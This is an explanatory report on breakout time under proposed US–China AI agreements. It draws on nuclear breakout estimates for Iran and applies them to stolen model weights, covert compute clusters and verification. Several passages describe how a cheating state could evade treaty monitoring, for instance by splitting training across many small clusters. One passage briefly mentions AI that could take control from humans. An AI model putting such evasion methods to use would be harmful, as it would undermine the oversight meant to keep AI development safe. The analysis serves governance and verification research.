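# Breakout time under AI agreements when frontier model weights can be stolen

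## What AI agreements would forbid, and why stolen weights matter

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need to reach a forbidden capability after it starts breaking the agreement. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, especially the 2015 deal with Iran. AI governance researchers have since applied it to possible future treaties, centred on the United States and China, that would limit how capable AI systems may become or stop their development for some years.

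The proposals rely mostly on things that inspectors can count. Advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, a handful of factories make those chips, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But a year of training produces a file that anyone with access can copy. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft. A country could therefore keep to every limit on chips and still lose its best model to a rival that intends to cheat. The rival would then need less time to reach the forbidden capability. Estimates of how much less come mostly from modelling and scenarios, because nobody has been able to measure it.

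### Weights, training and compute

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The program combines input text with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next word. The weights start as random numbers. During training, the computer repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast body of text, each time adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further training on particular tasks follows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the number of weights in modern systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

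Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. Weights are therefore worth stealing because the thief gets a trained model without having to do the original training. The thief can then run the model out of its developer's sight, remove its safeguards and train it further. All of this still requires chips, and a thief with few chips can run only a few copies.

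Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The economist Li Gan uses the word more broadly for a laboratory's chips, data centres and electricity. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), he divides compute among serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research, which all use the same chips. An inspector who finds a data centre therefore learns little until he also finds out what its chips are doing.

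Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, which researchers keep improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from earlier work that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years after an agreement is signed would achieve about as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP on the day of signing. Progress is also uneven. According to the same earlier work, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its own, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate.

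The likelihood of theft depends on who is trying. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways of attacking a model's weights and sorted defences into five security levels in a report it wrote with the chief executive of a security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND also found that developers may be unable to keep out a determined state without help from their own government, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI reached a similar conclusion about American data centres, including those still under construction. Gladstone also described an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. That account is second-hand, and the stolen intellectual property may not have included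 model weights.

### What a cap can limit

An agreement could cap capability, training compute or chips. Negotiators care about capability, but tests for it come after training, when the weights already exist. Scher and colleagues add that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Training compute is easier to cap because developers have to plan it in advance and inspectors can check it along the way, though capability can still rise under a FLOP cap as algorithms improve. Chips are the easiest to count because they are physical objects with serial numbers and buyers, but a count does not show how they are used. The two most detailed proposals each combine several of these limits and differ on research.

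### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit focused mainly on the risk of human extinction from AI. Their November 2025 draft agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council.

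The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and have to be monitored, while smaller runs would face neither requirement. This ceiling is low even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and class both as near the frontier at the time. They justify the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger starts and that setting the limit too high could do enormous harm.

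To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level of the outright ban, and about a week to reach 10^22, the lower threshold for monitoring. A cheat with a single cluster just under the chip limit would therefore find it hard to exceed the ban, but could quite easily exceed the monitoring threshold undetected.

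Chip limits alone would weaken at the threefold yearly rate, until consumer computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that advances general AI. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also confirm that the permitted mid-sized runs use only approved methods. The halt would last until the reasons for it no longer applied, potentially for decades.

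Scher and colleagues raise the objection that, because their draft agreement leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke it might reach superintelligence quickly. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still choose to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and they say they are optimistic that verification and the will to enforce would be enough. They concede that the political will for any such agreement does not yet exist.

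### Plan A

The second proposal, Plan A, is written as a story. It is the main scenario of *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his five coauthors present it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but they do predict that the consequences it describes would follow if governments adopted the plan. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the world puts superintelligence off until 2040. Gan, who tests his own model against the plan, says that it includes a pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040.

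Plan A begins with fairly conventional arms control. Each country declares its compute, and the whole world stops new training runs while the parties negotiate, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the fullest outline of the later steps, though the blogger behind it wrote some of the plan's text and openly supports it. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace old ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may enter. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and estimate that a covert project (a secret AI programme that breaches the deal) would need more than a decade with the rest. From the early 2030s, developers train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The pause follows,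 during which an enormous number of expert-level AIs work inside the guarded data centres on making their successors safe.

Plan A's restart date of 2040 is flexible. Astral Codex Ten calls it a convenience of the narrative and would accept a wait until 2100 if necessary. But the planners disagree with MIRI about the value of a longer pause, because they expect any deal to decay and hidden projects to get further the longer a pause lasts. By Astral Codex Ten's reckoning, the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge both dangers but still prefer a long halt, because nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve and a short pause might end too early. The case for MIRI's plan over Plan A is stronger if covert projects are slow and treaties durable, so estimates of breakout time affect the choice between the two plans as well as the details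 of each.

MIRI's proposal would suppress research, whereas Plan A would have every laboratory publish it. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that he wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights". Under Plan A, a cheat could therefore read the best algorithms in published research, and the weights would be almost the only secret worth stealing.

### Where diplomacy stands

No government has agreed to anything like either proposal, but after Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China each announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate line of communication for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two wordings side by side. The White House described a "Super Intelligence" dialogue whose next exchange would come by November 2026, and China's State Council described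 an AI dialogue that would meet in November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the names differ less than they seem to. Neither announcement defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a government would have to report a theft of weights.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* notes that he made no commitment to limit development. It also mentions Washington's accusation that Chinese companies copy American models by "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of another. Distillation can transfer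 some of a model's ability without access to its weights.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and to launch no major operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The written statements from the meeting don't include this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi only on the general aims of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

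Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so it may have served as the promised November exchange. No separate session seems to have been made public by late November. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the US opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 in Miami. The two governments have not announced any caps, chip declarations or inspections.

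### The cap and the forbidden level

Both proposals set a cap that parties promise not to exceed, and they set it below the forbidden level, which is the capability the agreement exists to prevent. In the MIRI draft, the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the forbidden level is superintelligence. The draft is also meant to keep AI development clear of an earlier danger point, AI that can automate AI research. In Plan A, the cap is a shared ceiling on capability, and the forbidden level is the superintelligence that a cheater might reach through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster.

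The distance between the two is a safety margin. MIRI's proposal sets its cap low because nobody knows how much training superintelligence would take, which leaves the width of its margin unknown. Plan A's margin narrows each time the parties raise the ceiling, and by 2035 it is the step from the best human experts to something beyond them. That step may take only months even if the gain in ability is large. In Gan's model, which uses illustrative numbers taken partly from the AI Futures Project, a leading developer at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes only about three months.

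The best model in lawful use may have been trained with more compute than the cap allows. The MIRI draft prohibits new training above 10^24 FLOP but lets people keep using existing models, some of which took several times as much. The most capable models an agreement allows make up the permitted frontier, and a thief would want one of these. A party that steals one starts its breakout from the permitted frontier, however far behind its own programme was, and only has to cover the remaining distance to the forbidden level. If the stolen model can do AI research, the party will also cover that distance faster.

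## How breakout time is calculated in nuclear agreements

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A bomb can also use plutonium, but Iran has no plant to separate it from spent reactor fuel, so the estimates for Iran concern uranium. Analysts work out how much enrichment the state would need to turn its present stock into one bomb's worth of material, then divide by the amount its machines can do in a year. Breakout time does not include the time needed to build the weapon.

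### Material and separative work

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Weapon designers want uranium with about 90 per cent U-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of U-235 as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains that much U-235.

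Analysts assume slightly different amounts. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021), a think tank that publishes its own estimates after each IAEA report, uses 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about a tenth less than the IAEA quantity. States with nuclear experience can build a bomb with even less. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) argues that Iran, which has never built a bomb, would probably need the full IAEA quantity or more because its engineers would waste some in manufacture.

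Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier U-238 drifts towards the wall and the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in U-235. Each machine does very little enrichment, so engineers link many of them into a cascade. The cascade takes in feed and puts out an enriched product and a depleted waste stream called the tails.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). As the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the work required depends only on the concentrations of U-235 in the feed, the product and the tails, whatever the technology. Each stream has a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the fraction of U-235. The separative work equals the total value of the product and tails minus the total value of the feed.

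A plant that leaves 0.4 per cent U-235 in its tails needs about 288 kg of natural uranium to make 1 kg enriched to 90 per cent, and discards the other 287 kg. The formula then gives about 170 SWU for that kilogram, or roughly 4,700 SWU for a bomb's worth. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, uses a round figure of 5,000 in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Washington Institute, March 2015). Iran was then running about 9,000 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, which each do between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU a year each, they would have taken six to seven months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium.

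### How much work the stock already contains

Iran did not have to start from natural uranium, though, and Heinonen's estimate fell to three months once he allowed for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. The estimate fell because most of the separation happens at low enrichment levels. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them U-235, and loses no U-235 in its tails (a real plant loses some), it has to remove about 825 atoms of U-238 to reach 4 per cent. It then has to remove another 140 to reach 20 per cent, 23 more to reach 60 per cent, and only four more to reach 90 per cent.

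The physicist Richard Garwin built a spreadsheet for the full calculation, and Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute published some results from it. The first three rows below are those results scaled to 25 kg of U-235. The row for 60 per cent comes from the same formula. The last column assumes 5,060 IR-1s, the number Iran could run under the 2015 deal, each doing 1 SWU a year.

| Uranium at the start | Amount needed for one bomb | Separative work left | Share of work already done | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
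|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 8,000 kg | 4,730 SWU | none | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 760 kg | 1,760 SWU | 63% | 4 months |
| 19.75% | 130 kg | 490 SWU | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 120 SWU | 97% | 9 days |

These shares shift a little with the tails and the final enrichment. Holdren assumes 0.3 per cent tails and a 93 per cent product, and finds that 71 per cent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, finds that as much as 99 per cent is done by 60 per cent enrichment. His numbers are consistent with a final step that leaves about 20 per cent U-235 in the tails. Such a step uses more of the stock for each bomb but roughly halves the remaining work, so a state with plenty of 60 per cent uranium can use it to break out faster.

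The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser have called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase that the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, repeated in its criticism of the coming deal (FPRI (2015)). A limit on centrifuges therefore achieves little if the state can keep the enriched uranium they have already produced.

### How the 2015 deal reached one year

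Before an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges. It had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment, and enough at 3.67 per cent for about six more. American negotiators had instructions to extend breakout time to a year and hold it there for a decade or longer, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

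Iran concluded the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015 with the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level.

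The stock limit left Iran with just over a quarter of the uranium needed for a bomb. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, the rest being fluorine, and a bomb takes about 760 kg at 3.67 per cent. Starting from that stock would reduce the work required from 4,700 SWU to about 3,900. At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 machines would finish in a little over nine months. At 0.75 SWU, the low end of Heinonen's range, they would need just over a year.

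The online essay *Coming Up Short* estimates that Iran would need about nine months: seven to produce enough uranium at 3.67 per cent, then just under two to enrich it to 90 per cent. It then adds time for reconnecting the cascades for higher enrichment, which brings the total closer to a year, though it admits that this step involves some hand-waving. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, estimates a full year with 5,060 centrifuges, ten months with 6,104 and 6.8 months with 9,000. Those figures are consistent with a requirement of about 5,000 SWU, an output of 1 SWU per centrifuge per year and no existing stock of enriched uranium. "One year" was therefore a fair description of the limits, but assumptions about centrifuge performance and reconnection could change it by two or three months.

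Negotiators could have reached the same breakout time with other combinations, such as more stock and fewer centrifuges, but the limits do not trade off evenly. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that, if the stock stayed at 300 kg, Iran would need the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1s to break out in four weeks, 13 times as many as the deal allowed. With no extra centrifuges, 130 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent would cut the time to about five weeks.

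### Breakout at secret sites

All these estimates assume that Iran would use the plants it had declared to the IAEA, where inspectors would probably notice. American intelligence agencies thought that Iran was more likely to build a bomb at undeclared sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, which calls this a "sneak-out". The one-year figure did not account for a covert programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) points out. (The service does research for the US Congress.)

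Heinonen describes several ways a state could secretly enrich uranium for a bomb, including building a separate chain, from the uranium mine to the last centrifuge. It could also produce low-enriched uranium openly and then move it to a small hidden plant for the final enrichment. According to Defense One, breakout would take much longer if Iran used only secret sites, because it could not draw on all of its known material and machines. Diverting the declared stock removes much of that delay. Goldston calculates that one cascade of 175 IR-6s, a more advanced Iranian centrifuge, could turn 60 per cent enriched uranium into one bomb's worth every 25 days. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* adds that better centrifuges let a state make its secret sites smaller and easier to hide.

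In response, the deal's defenders pointed to inspections. Iran had to report more of its nuclear activities, and the IAEA gained the right to timely inspections at undeclared sites. The Congressional Research Service reports that IAEA and American officials were confident, both before and after the deal took effect, that they could detect a breakout at open or secret facilities. Heinonen was less sure, noting that the Russian centrifuge programme had gone undetected for years, that outsiders had been slow to find the programmes in Iraq and Libya, and that a Syrian reactor and a North Korean centrifuge plant had come as surprises. Neither the United States nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran is producing bomb material in secret.

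### From uranium to a weapon

A state that has the uranium still has to convert it from gas to metal, cast and machine a core, and fit the core with explosives and a detonation system that compress it evenly. It then has to make the device small enough for a missile. When the negotiations ended in 2015, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need a year to build a working device, not counting enrichment. They assumed Iran could do this work while it enriched uranium, so the total time to a device remained about a year.

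Later estimates vary widely. A State Department official still estimated about a year in April 2022. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" but did not explain his assumptions. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for enrichment and two years for the whole bomb.

The Arms Control Association thinks that leaving out these steps makes the danger look closer than it is. It also objects to basing the estimate on a single bomb. Iran has never tested a nuclear device, and a lone untested weapon would be a poor deterrent, so a government that accepted the risks of breaking out would probably want several. Making several would take more uranium and more time, and would increase the risk of detection. The Association concedes that a state can hide the later steps more easily than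 enrichment. That is a good reason to measure breakout time at the enrichment plants, because once the uranium leaves them, other governments know much less about where it is and what the state is doing with it.

### The argument over one year

Supporters of the deal valued the 12 months because they gave other governments time to respond. Heinonen tried to work out how much of that time they would have. If Iran cheated openly, he thought the IAEA would notice within two weeks at worst, and its board would need another week or two before it could refer the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran tried to conceal the breach, inspectors would rely on environmental samples, whose results take at least two months. Confirming them with a second set and hearing Iran's explanations would take at least another month. By his estimate, that left only three or four months to act.

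Before the terms were final, when the press reported that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges, he calculated a breakout time of about nine months from natural uranium, or seven to eight months if Iran also kept 500 kg of low-enriched gas. The final deal was stricter on both counts, which answers part of his objection. With a one-year breakout time, a three-month delay in detection would leave about nine months to respond. But he also warned that Iran could argue for many months over what counted as a breach, or could "creep out" by letting its stock drift above the limit. Creeping out had already happened on a small scale under the interim agreement, when Iran's stock stayed above the level it was supposed to return to.

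Other critics accepted the measure but complained that the one-year breakout time would not last. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), Iran could expand centrifuge manufacturing after the eighth year, install more advanced models from the eleventh, and apparently deploy two of those models without restriction after the thirteenth. Heinonen expected future centrifuges to be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1, which would cut breakout time sharply even if the number of machines stayed the same.

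The Arms Control Association's deeper criticism is that breakout time measures a state's capability but not its intentions. From 2019 to 2020 Iran's breakout time fell by at least half, yet the State Department found no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The Association worries that a short breakout time could encourage governments to attack before that time runs out, and that an attack could persuade the target to seek a weapon after all. It still calls limits on breakout time a critical benefit of the deal, and wants governments to combine them with diplomacy that gives Iran reasons not to build a bomb.

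In 2021, a State Department official defended breakout time more modestly to the Congressional Research Service, calling it a useful way to quantify American goals and organise the negotiation over enrichment. It works well for that purpose because it puts limits on uranium stocks and centrifuges on a common scale. It is much weaker as a forecast of when Iran would have a bomb, since Iran might never try to build one, and might use a hidden plant if it did.

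### Iran's breakout time since 2018

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in announced steps, saying it would return to them if the other parties gave it the promised sanctions relief. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months.

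In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal, and from April it stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By November 2021 the Institute for Science and International Security judged that Iran's uranium enriched to about 20 and 60 per cent was enough for one bomb if enriched further. In March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week. The Institute estimated 12 days in September 2023, as Bernard (2023) reported in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

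Governments also tried to revive the deal during these years. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, calculated that a revival would give a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months, assuming Iran stored its surplus centrifuges as it had under the original deal. American officials agreed that the time would be less than a year. The same 300 kg limit on uranium would have given less time than in 2015 because Iran's engineers had since learned to run better centrifuges and would use them in any later attempt.

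In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The Institute found that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The fate of the uranium is much less clear. Just before the attack Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. By Goldston's calculation, Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into that stock and would need only 564 more to raise it to 90 per cent. Iran Watch estimated that, once Iran had set up new sites, breakout could take less than a month if most of the material and some centrifuges were recoverable, and several years if little or nothing was.

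A second American and Israeli campaign began in February 2026. In May, Reuters reported that American intelligence still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to finish a weapon, the same as after the 2025 strikes and up from three to six months before them (Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*). These estimates include the time to build the bomb, so they can't be compared with the one-week estimates for the uranium alone. The White House replied that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026).

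Holdren thinks it is impossible to give a current breakout time from public information. As an illustration, he estimates that if Iran recovered a quarter of its 60 per cent enriched uranium and 1 per cent of its centrifuges, about 200 machines, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs in four and a half months. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was buried under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. However, the IAEA (2026) saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 per cent enriched uranium.

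Inspectors cannot settle the question because Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites since the 2025 strikes. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency also does not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Iran says it cannot discuss restarting inspections while Trump threatens further attacks. The day before the report, Trump suggested that there was no need for a deal.

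An estimate of breakout time under an AI agreement needs the same inputs as a nuclear one: the stock a party starts with, how fast it can work, the target it has to reach, and how long the other parties need to detect the breach and respond.

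## Breakout time for AI without any theft

Analysts can calculate breakout time for an AI agreement in almost the same way as for a nuclear one, with effective compute in place of separative work, AI chips in place of centrifuges, and the best model the party can already use in place of its uranium stock. A party that steals nothing has to reach the breakout threshold with its own chips and whatever others have published. Its breakout time is the baseline for judging how much a theft would help.

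The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows the inputs nearly as well as the IAEA knew Iran's centrifuges.

### Where the nuclear inputs fit badly

Negotiators with Iran could state their target as 25 kg of U-235, and physics determines how much enrichment that takes. Nobody can define superintelligence in comparable units or say how much computation would produce it, so drafters of AI agreements use training compute instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024) do this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they call training compute a proxy and say they chose it because the field understands AI safety too poorly to discuss a better goal. They add that governments may later have to limit inference and post-training (the further training that follows the main run) as well. Since breakout time is proportional to the compute needed, a tenfold error about the forbidden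 level of compute makes the estimated time wrong by a factor of ten.

The rate of work is also less stable for AI than for uranium. An IR-1 centrifuge does at most about 1 SWU a year, however much uranium the state has already enriched. An AI chip has a fixed speed too, but researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP, about three times as much each year by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, and stronger models may help them find more. Enriching uranium also gets easier near the end, but anyone with the formula can calculate that effect in advance, whereas the speedup for AI depends on discoveries not yet made.

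Chips also have many more lawful uses than highly enriched uranium. A data centre could answer customers' questions by day and train a forbidden model on the same chips at night. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of what their chips do, so that inspectors can check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a large training run. Inspectors could also try to recognise training from outside signals such as power use, though Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to hide it. They are more optimistic about limiting data flow between groups of chips, because training needs much faster connections than answering text queries.

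The Iran deal bound a country that had no bomb and a known number of declared centrifuges. An AI agreement would start with millions of chips already in use around the world and several companies at or near the frontier.

### A pause defined by its breakout time

In an essay posted online in September 2026, an advocate of a pause proposed using breakout time as the limit. The parties would set the permitted frontier at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need some minimum time to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. The author prefers this to freezing AI at today's frontier, banning a list of dangerous abilities, or capping chips and training runs, because those limits specify how far developers may go but not how quickly a cheat could go further. A model 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability might do no harm itself, yet let a cheat cover the remaining 20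 per cent before anyone noticed.

The author wants an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years. AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment, and the author wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, so that slow human institutions have time to react. An estimate of three years that turns out to be one would be tolerable, but an estimate of one year that turns out to be four months would not. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and offers as partial support that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

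The author thinks that, at current rates, AI is one to two years from being able to improve itself without human help, so a freeze at today's frontier would miss the target. The essay therefore recommends destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, and lowering the limits again if circumstances change. Tighter chip limits could achieve the same breakout time. In the author's example, the parties might keep a stronger model but allow each organisation half as many chips, much as the negotiators with Iran could have traded uranium against centrifuges.

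The essay describes dangerous AI in two ways. The first is AI that could take control from humans or help individuals commit mass-casualty attacks. The second, used with the target of two to three years, is AI that can fully improve itself or help someone carry out a biological attack. AI might well meet the second description earlier, which would shorten the breakout time. The author wrote quickly to publish before the summit, concedes that parts are underspecified, and does not calculate a breakout time for any particular model or number of chips.

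### The baseline formula

The simplest version of that calculation is

T = E / (S × A)

where T is the breakout time, E is the effective compute still needed to reach the forbidden level, S is the useful speed of the covert project's chips in FLOP per second, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. If the project uses the algorithms that were available when analysts estimated E, then A is 1. If it finds a method that needs a third of the computation, A is 3 and the time falls to a third.

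Suppose a hidden cluster has 100,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft agreement rates sixteen H100s at 15,840 trillion operations a second, or just under 10^15 each. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so assume they deliver 35 per cent of their rated speed. The cluster then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a second. Suppose also that the best permitted model took 10^27 FLOP to train, and that the forbidden level is either slightly higher, at 1.2 × 10^27, or much higher, at 3 × 10^27. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows where the real forbidden level is.

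| Effective compute needed | Time with fixed algorithms | Time if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP (best permitted model) | 11 months | 8 months |
| 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP (nearby forbidden level) | 13 months | 9 months |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP (distant forbidden level) | 33 months | 15 months |

In the last column, the project's later work counts for more because its algorithms keep improving. If T₀ is the time in years with fixed algorithms, the shorter time T with improving algorithms satisfies (3^T − 1) / ln 3 = T₀. Algorithmic improvement matters most for the distant level because it has longer to build up.

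A covert project would probably fall between the two columns. The threefold rate reflects the work of the whole field, which a small secret team could not match alone. MIRI's draft would ban most such research, so little would reach the team from outside. Under Plan A the team could read everything that others publish, but the planners want permitted progress to come mainly from extra chips, partly because ideas, unlike chips, spread to cheats. Under either plan, a single discovery at the outset that saved as much as the transformer did, 7.2-fold, would cut the 33 months to less than five.

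The formula also gives the chip limit needed for a chosen breakout time. To keep this project at least two years from the nearby forbidden level, other governments would have to hold it below about 54,000 chips, or about 15,000 if its algorithms improved threefold a year. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP works only if inspectors have already found the chips, and it would not slow this project, because a cluster of 100,000 chips reaches that total in about eight hours.

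*How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by the research group Epoch AI, contains a similar calculation for an open American national project. It estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would deliver around 3 × 10^29 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP a second, that many chips would deliver only 2.3 × 10^29 even if they never idled. The gap may come from how the unit is defined. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while MIRI's rating uses 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 is about half as fast. A covert project that could train its model at the lower precision might therefore finish in about half the time in the table. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also warns that counting operations leaves out memory and software, which affect a chip's actual performance.

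### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts time from when the cluster is running. Before that, the project has to obtain 100,000 chips, which would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and house, cool and power them. The chips alone draw about 70 megawatts at the H100's rated 700 watts each. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading systems, with more than 100,000 chips, use as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

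A cheat could avoid needing one conspicuous building by spreading the chips over many small sites linked through the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a gap in the draft agreement, since 100,000 chips could be split into 6,250 clusters that each stayed within the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The paper reviews published work on distributed training and uses a simulator to extrapolate from smaller experiments to scales that nobody has tried. MIRI then added a memory limit to the draft's definition of a cluster. The simulator predicts that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on such clusters and requires five times as many of them. Slow connections would also push efficiency below the 35 per cent in the example, unless the team found better methods.

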